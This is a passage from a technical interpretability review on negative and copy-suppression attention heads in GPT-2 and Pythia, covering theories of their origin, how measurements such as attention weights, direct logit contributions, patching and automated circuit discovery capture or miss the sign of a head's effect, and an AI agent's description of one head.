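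The transplanted head computes its own attention from the early model's residual stream, so it can work only if that stream already contains a signal that directs the head to the repeated name. This could be, for example, the prediction that the copying heads have just written, which copy suppression would use, or a signal that the name has occurred before.

The experiments do not separate these two possibilities. At the end of training, replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name reduced L8H9's attention from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost none of this effect passed directly from the MLP to the head, so other components must carry it, but Dahiya and Blondin did not identify them. A better test would remove the copying heads from the finished model and check whether L8H9 still attends to the repeated name. L8H9 is clearly a suppressing head, but calling it a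 copy-suppression head is a guess until someone runs that test.

There is less evidence from other model families. In two copies of GPT-2 small trained by researchers at Stanford, the head that later mattered most had almost no effect at step 1,500. Replacing it at the end of training reduced the logit difference by 1.9 in one copy and 1.5 in the other. Dahiya and Blondin call these suppressing heads, but they selected the heads by that reduction and don't report where the heads attend or what they write. The same method could select a name mover that raises the right name's logit. In OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Dahiya and Blondin studied the residual stream at the repeated name, not a suppressing head.

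### Overconfidence as a reason for negative heads

McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative theories of why training produces negative heads. One is that the heads curb overconfidence, which resembles Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging. Extra confidence in an already likely word lowers the loss only slightly if the word is right, but raises it a lot if the word is wrong.

Two findings support this theory. L10H7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, and it raises the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when probability is more spread out. The researchers measured entropy with and without each head's direct output and found that most heads lower it. L11H10 also raises it, but less than L10H7 does.

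The entropy result shows that predictions become more concentrated without L10H7. The paper therefore probably has the direction reversed when it says that removing the head's direct effect tips the model from overconfident to underconfident.

Other evidence fits the theory poorly. In the list-sorting model, removing the suppressing head made predictions less concentrated, so that head had been increasing the model's confidence. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that such heads adjust copying in whichever direction improves predictions on the training data. In their model, this meant increasing confidence, because the copying was nearly always right. The theory also does not easily explain why fine-tuning by Chhabra and colleagues strengthened the negative heads even though the promoted name was always correct.

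The Pythia checkpoints pose another problem for the theory. Just before L8H9 began to suppress the repeated name, that name had an average probability of 2.4 per cent, far below the range where extra confidence stops helping. The theory could still be right if the head formed because of other, much more confident predictions in ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues propose checking this by looking at the texts on which a negative head helps most while it is forming.

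### Shared embeddings and naive copying

Another theory is that negative heads might form to cancel a tendency to repeat the current word, which comes from GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The current word's embedding stays in the residual stream, and with a shared matrix it favours predicting the same word next. After "and", for example, the model would tend to predict another "and".

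The strongest negative heads McDougall and colleagues found were in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and the Stanford copies, each of which uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Suppression also appears in Pythia, which uses separate matrices, so the theory based on a shared matrix cannot be the whole explanation. That theory predicts that negative heads in GPT-2 attend to the current token early in training, before they learn to attend to earlier ones. The Stanford checkpoints would allow a direct test. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with strongly negative eigenvalues that attended mainly to the current token, and these fit the prediction better than L10H7 does.

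The remaining theory is that negative heads correct naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear again once they have appeared in a text. Early heads could learn this rule and apply it too broadly, as in "All's fair in love and love", and later heads could then learn to suppress these mistakes. McDougall and colleagues point out that L10H7's failure to suppress many function words is compatible with all three theories.

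If naive copying is the reason for suppression, suppression should form along with the copying or soon after it. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy-suppression heads in Pythia both emerge after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens. Dahiya and Blondin dated the two more closely in their own 160M model, using checkpoints every 50 steps around the low point. The copying heads were already reliably harmful at step 1,800, the first checkpoint tested, and a group of suppressing heads first became reliably helpful at step 6,000.

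This is the best evidence so far for any of the three theories, because the harmful copying exists before the suppression that later offsets it. But it shows only the order in which the two appear, and Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge that they cannot explain why copying comes first. Suppression may have nothing to act on until copying exists, or the model may learn copying sooner from the training text.

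Their experiments with models trained from scratch suggest that the data plays a part. In one, models saw three symbols and usually had to repeat the last one. In the 2 to 10 per cent of cases where the last symbol matched the first, the correct answer was the middle one. All ten models did worse than chance on these exceptions at some point in training. A common copying rule with rare exceptions is therefore enough to produce the dip, though the researchers did not look for suppressing heads in these models.

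Two other small models, trained only on web text, also came to favour the repeated name, but neither developed a strong preference for the correct one. At least in models of that size, effective suppression doesn't always follow harmful copying.

Training can also remove bad copying altogether. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences that ended with a random name that had not appeared earlier, so copying was always wrong. Fine-tuning removed the name movers' ability to copy and also disrupted the negative heads. Suppression may be worth learning only when copying is right often enough for the model to keep it. Researchers could test this by varying how often repeated words are correct in the training text, or by blocking the copying heads during training, and checking whether suppression heads still form.

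## Which measurements show the direction

A measurement can distinguish L10H7 from a name mover only if it depends on what each head writes and keeps the sign of the result. Raw attention does neither, and some more elaborate measurements use the head's output but discard the sign, so they can't distinguish the two either.

The invented heads A and B both put an attention weight of 0.8 on "Mary". Per unit of attention, A adds 3.0 to the name's logit and B subtracts 2.0.

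### Attention weights and vector lengths

Raw attention gives 0.8 for both heads, so it can't tell them apart.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the whole vector that a head takes from a position, which is the attention weight times the length of the transformed value vector. This corrects for the fact that an attention weight can be large even when the position contributes little. In BERT, an earlier language model from Google, many heads gave large weights to separator tokens, but the vectors they took from those positions were short.

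A length can't be negative, however, so reversing the sign of every number in a head's output matrix would leave the measure unchanged. If A and B write exactly along the unembedding vector of "Mary", and that vector has length 1, the measure gives 2.4 for A and 1.6 for B. A reader might conclude that B copies the name slightly less strongly than A.

### Weights with and without a sign

The diagonal entry for "Mary" in the OV table is +3.0 for A and −2.0 for B, so attending to "Mary" raises its logit in A and lowers it in B. The copy score and negative copy score of Wang and colleagues use the same information. These measurements don't show whether a head ever attends to the name in a real sentence, and they leave out whatever the middle layers add at the name's position.

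A measurement of a head's weights can't show whether the head raises or lowers a token's probability if it discards the sign. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the set of directions one head can write to with the set a later head's query can read from. Its score is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets, and squaring removes the sign. In GPT-2 small, the link from L10H7 to L11H10 was among the 20 strongest of this type, which fits the evidence that L11H10 adjusts to what L10H7 has already suppressed.

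But L10H7 would get the same score if the sign of its output matrix were reversed, because the reversed matrix covers the same directions. The score suggests that L10H7 can influence where L11H10 attends, but it doesn't show whether L10H7 makes L11H10 attend more or less to "Mary".

A test based on swapping weights can rate two heads with opposite effects as interchangeable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) estimate how similar two heads are by exchanging their OV circuits, and separately their QK circuits, and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If heads A and B are in the same layer and have identical attention patterns, exchanging their OV circuits changes nothing, because the model adds the two outputs together and "Mary" gains 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8 either way.

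L10H7 and the name mover L10H0 are in the same layer and both attend mainly to "Mary", so the test may well understate the difference between them. But their patterns are not identical, and Haklay and colleagues found that L10H0 was generally closer to the other name movers than to heads of other kinds.

### Direct contributions and what they leave out

The direct logit contribution is +2.4 for A and −1.6 for B. It includes both the head's attention and what the head writes in the actual sentence, and it keeps the sign. Of the measurements compared here, it takes the least work to tell L10H7 from a name mover on a given prompt.

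A head's direct contribution to a logit leaves out its effects through later components. Gema and colleagues describe three sources of error. The final normalisation rescales the head's output, later heads can amplify or cancel it, and later MLPs can make it point towards the answer when it didn't before. Cancellation can give the total effect the opposite sign from the direct contribution. If head A directly adds 2.4 to the logit for "Mary" but causes a later head to subtract 3.0, A's total effect is to lower that logit by 0.6.

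This matters more for early heads than for L10H7. Gema and colleagues found that a score based on direct contributions picked out several first-layer heads in Google's Gemma-3-12B that activation patching did not. The two methods shared only three of their top ten heads in that model and two in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Later layers may undo the contributions of those first-layer heads, or the heads may matter only as a group. The comparison could not distinguish these explanations.

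One way to find a component's indirect effect is to subtract its direct effect from its total effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the total effect as many patching studies do, by running the model on an altered prompt and inserting the component's output from the original prompt. To isolate the direct effect, the paper inserts that output only just before the final normalisation, so that no later layer can respond. It also scores the correct answer's logit relative to the average logit of all four options, because some components help by lowering the logits of wrong options.

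### Path patching and the choice of score

Path patching gives the opposite signs because it removes a head's information. If the replacement output favours neither name, patching head A lowers the logit difference by 2.4 and patching head B raises it by 1.6. The method is designed to exclude the reactions of other heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the logit difference can change because either answer's logit changed. Measuring the logit of "Mary" alone removes this ambiguity, but it can also pick up components that shift many logits together and so hardly affect the probabilities. It is safer to record both names' logits and compare them with the average logit over the vocabulary.

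Probability is a worse measure than the logit difference, particularly for negative heads. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched heads' outputs from the original indirect object prompts into altered ones. Patching in a negative head's output should make the correct name less likely. But in one set of altered prompts, the name's average probability was already about 0.03, so it could fall by at most that much, and the test missed L11H10. When they replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the test also missed L10H7. Both heads still showed up in the logit difference.

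When a name's probability is low, raising its logit changes the probability more than lowering it by the same amount. From a starting probability of 0.03, a head that raises the name's logit by 2 brings the probability to 0.19, a gain of 0.16. A head that lowers the logit by 2 brings the probability to 0.004, a loss of 0.026, which is about a sixth of the gain.

Patching in the other direction avoids most of this problem. If "Mary" starts at a probability of 0.70 in the original prompt, removing a head that subtracted 1.6 from the "Mary" logit raises the probability to 0.92. The probability has plenty of room to rise that much, though it would have less if the model had started out nearly certain.

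### Ablation and the reactions to it

If no other head reacts, ablating B raises the logit of "Mary" by 1.6 and ablating A lowers it by 2.4. Suppose instead that B is in a later layer and its attention to "Mary" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when A is ablated. B then subtracts 0.4 instead of 1.6, so the logit falls by only 1.2.

Ablation shows how the whole model behaves without a head, including any self-repair, but it poorly measures what the head itself writes.

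The table uses this version of the example for ablation.

| Measurement | Head A | Head B | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on "Mary" | 0.8 | 0.8 | What the head writes |
| Length of the weighted vector | 2.4 | 1.6 | The sign of the write |
| OV diagonal entry for "Mary" | +3.0 | −2.0 | Attention and context in a given sentence |
| Direct contribution to "Mary" | +2.4 | −1.6 | Effects through later components |
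| Change in logit difference after path patching | −2.4 | +1.6 | Reactions of other heads, and which name's logit changed |
| Change in "Mary" logit after ablation | −1.2 | +1.6 | The head's own share of the change |

A change in the loss is even harder to interpret. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads by whether their largest attention weights tended to be high on the same texts, then ablated whole groups. Ablating one such group in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, lowered the loss. The group could contain suppressing heads, if suppression is a mistake on that text, but it could also contain heads that copy the wrong word or add something unhelpful without changing the probability of the words they attend to.

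The size of an ablation effect also depends heavily on the score used to measure it. In Pythia-1B on natural text, Xu ablated a group of heads and compared the effect with that of ablating randomly chosen heads. The effect on the loss differed by 1.95 standard deviations, while the effect on the correct token's logit differed by 52.5. Xu suggests that later parts of the model partly made up for the missing heads.

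### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before anyone had described negative name movers, researchers were arguing about how much attention weights explain. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying film reviews. They found that the attention a word received correlated only weakly with other estimates of its importance. For the same text, they could also often find very different attention weights that barely changed the prediction.

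In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights for every text with the same parameters. They therefore trained complete models to give predictions similar to the original model's but with different attention. They then used the attention weights from each model to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original model's weights worked better than the others, which suggests that they had captured something real about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation based on attention weights isn't worthless just because another explanation is possible.

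The experiments mostly measured how much a word mattered, not whether it counted for or against the prediction. Jain and Wallace compared attention with the absolute size of a gradient and with the total change in the output when they deleted a word. Neither quantity can be negative, so even a perfect correlation with attention would not have shown the direction of a word's effect.

L10H7's attention identifies the source of the head's effect, tracks the effect's size and, as the experiments with false statements showed, influences the model's answers. That is much of what a defender of attention might ask for, but it doesn't show the effect's direction, so a reader could still wrongly expect the word to become more likely.

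These heads therefore support a narrower criticism than "attention is not explanation". An attention weight can indicate the right source token and, within one head, track the size of the effect without showing whether the head raises or lowers that token's probability.

A head's attention pattern does not always show whether the model relies on that head. Xu followed heads through training and found that a sharp attention pattern and a useful function can appear separately. In two models, heads that eventually attend to the start of the text were already important about 2 billion training tokens before that pattern formed. At one checkpoint, previous-token heads had a sharp pattern, but ablating them gave no sign that the model relied on them. Experiments like those on L10H7 are needed to show that a particular head's attention matters.

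### Reading the map once the sign is known

If the problem with attention maps is a missing sign, one can look up the sign once for each head and write it next to the head's name. The diagonal of a head's OV table has only 50,257 entries in GPT-2, so checking all 144 heads takes little compute.

For L10H7 this works well, as long as the reader remembers the exceptions for function words and related forms.

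Labeling a head with a single direction works less well when its effect varies across tokens or during training. While the list-sorting model was training, one of its heads copied only part of the range of numbers. A single sign for that head would have been wrong for many tokens, though the full diagonal would have shown which ones. L4H6 in Pythia-160M stopped acting as a name mover partway through training, so a label based on an early checkpoint might not apply to a later one.

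L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B, which raises the probability of some kinds of answer and lowers that of others, is a harder case. If it promotes a fixed group of geographical words, much of its effect may fall on words other than the one it attends to, and the diagonal would not show that effect. The same is true of the head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises "Yuki". For such heads, one would have to calculate the contribution to the specific answer in each sentence.

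After one check of a head's weights, its attention maps can show the direction of its effect if nearly all common tokens have diagonal entries of the same sign and the effect of interest is the one on the attended word. L10H7 meets both conditions fairly well, but an attention map can't show whether another head does.

### Retrieval heads that attention scores miss

Gema and colleagues compared attention with direct contributions in models much larger than GPT-2. They were looking for retrieval heads, which find the information needed to answer a question in a long text. Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), adds up a head's direct contributions to the correct answer that come from the relevant passage. It then subtracts those that come from the rest of the text, scaled to the length of the passage.

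Several earlier methods score a head by adding up its attention weights on relevant positions, sometimes multiplying each weight by a non-negative number. Gema and colleagues prove that these methods can't separate two heads with the same attention pattern and different output weights, because the output weights don't appear in the score. This includes a head and a duplicate with its output matrix reversed, so a copying head and a suppressing head with identical attention must get the same score.

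To test how much this matters in practice, the researchers built a control identical to LOCOS except that it used the attention weight in place of the contribution. They used each method to choose heads and compared the two on NoLiMa, a benchmark where the question and the relevant passage share few words. They replaced the chosen heads' queries with average ones, so that the heads could no longer direct their attention in response to the text. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct wording appears in the right order. A lower score after this ablation means that the method had found heads that mattered more to the model's answers.

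| Model | Heads ablated | ROUGE-L, heads chosen by LOCOS | ROUGE-L, heads chosen by attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before any ablation. The attention-only control found many important heads, but ablating the heads that LOCOS found eliminated all correct answers. The two methods did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

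On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only control did much better when the researchers ablated 20 or 50 heads. They suspected that direct contributions were misleading in this model, so they tried a learned correction for how later layers usually transform the residual stream. This closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads but made the choice of the top few worse. They conclude that, for this model, where a head attends indicates its importance better than any measure of its output they tried.

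The reversal is consistent with the proof. Attention-only scores cannot distinguish heads with the same attention pattern, but they can still rank heads well if the heads that attend most to the passage happen to be the ones that matter.

The study examines heads that attention-based methods overlook and doesn't address heads whose effect those methods get backwards. LOCOS takes a head's contribution to the answer from the relevant passage and subtracts its contribution from the rest of the text. A suppressing head would often get a negative score, because it makes the answer less likely when it attends to the passage. But a head that makes the answer more likely mainly by attending elsewhere also gets a negative score, and one that makes it less likely mainly by attending elsewhere gets a positive score. The passage's contribution before the subtraction is therefore a better measure for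 finding suppressing heads.

Gema and colleagues also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, and performance changed little. If many of those heads strongly suppressed correct answers, we might expect ablating them to improve performance. But other components could have compensated, so this is only weak evidence about suppression in these models.

### Automated searches that drop negative heads

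Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, a program that finds circuits by going through the connections between components and removing those that affect a chosen score by less than a set threshold. When the score was the logit difference on the indirect object task, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold.

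In the example, removing B raises the logit difference from 1.8 to 3.4. A program that keeps a component only if removing it lowers the score will discard B, however low the threshold. The resulting circuit will score very well on the task, even though it is missing a component that has a large effect on the model's output.

KL divergence doesn't have this problem in principle, since it grows whenever the predictions move away from the original model's, in either direction. With KL divergence and a low threshold, ACDC recovered L10H7 and L11H10, but it also included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not found, such as L9H2 and L11H11. At higher thresholds, ACDC again missed the negative heads.

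The example suggests why. Removing A lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.86 to 0.35, a KL divergence of 0.54. Removing B raises it from 0.86 to 0.97, a divergence of 0.11. A's contribution to the logit is one and a half times as large as B's, but removing A produces five times the divergence, because the probability of "Mary" is already high and has little room to rise. A divergence threshold of 0.3 would keep A and drop B.

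Some methods find the negative heads without measuring direction. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then measures how much the deviation contributes to later parts of the model. The score reflects only the size of this contribution, so the method easily finds the negative name movers. The paper acknowledges that the highest-ranked heads may work against the task.

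O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, identify the heads in a circuit without using a task score. They train a small sparse autoencoder on the outputs of GPT-2 small's heads for five ordinary task sentences and five with a third name in place of the repeated one. They then give each head's output a code for its most active feature, and count a head as part of the circuit if many of its codes appear only for the ordinary sentences. The predicted circuit has 40 heads, including both L10H7 and L11H10.

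Neither method shows whether a head is negative, because a head's output can differ between two kinds of sentence whether it copies a name or suppresses one. O'Neill and Bui could recognise the two negative heads because Wang and colleagues had already labelled them. In an unfamiliar model, it would make sense to search for heads by the size of their effect and then measure the sign of each head's direct contribution.

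A head's absence from an automatically discovered circuit is weak evidence that the model lacks it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a sequence, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Runs on the same kind of input kept different connections, yet the circuits seemed to perform the same computation. Researchers who find no suppressing head in one run should therefore try other runs and scores before concluding that the model has none.

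### An AI's account of L10H7

Researchers have also begun using AI systems to work out what individual heads do. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, that ran experiments on heads from published circuits and described their functions. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared these descriptions with those of the human researchers. To check whether the models might have memorized the published results, the team also asked both models about the indirect object circuit without any experiments.

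GPT-5 described L10H7 as a "subject suppressor" that attends to the subject and lowers its logit. L10H7 does lower the logit of the name it attends to, but in the Mary-and-John prompt that name is "Mary", not the subject "John". GPT-5's description therefore implies that the head helps the task score, when it actually harms it.

The paper prints GPT-5's answer as evidence that the model has memorized the published circuit, and does not present this as an error. But the paper's own summary of the circuit conflicts with the answer. It describes L10H7 and L11H10 as sharing the name movers' properties but writing in the opposite direction of the names they attend to. GPT-5 also left out L11H10 and listed L7H6 as an S-inhibition head, which it is not in the published circuit.

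The mistake is understandable, because lowering the wrong name's probability is a sensible way to solve the task, and the same paper lists a head in Pythia-160M, L8H9, that does this. GPT-5 was answering from memory, so its answer is not an example of an AI misreading an attention map, and it doesn't show that the agent reached the same conclusion from its experiments.

The agent's tools could show whether a head raises or lowers a token's probability, but the logit lens's default setting makes this harder to see. When the agent applies the logit lens to a head's output, it normally gets only the 20 tokens with the highest probability. For L10H7, "Mary" would be near the bottom of the vocabulary, so the agent would not see it without asking for it by name. The patching tool is more helpful because it reports how a token's probability changes when the agent replaces the head's output. According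 to the agent's instructions, a rise means the head had been lowering that token's probability.
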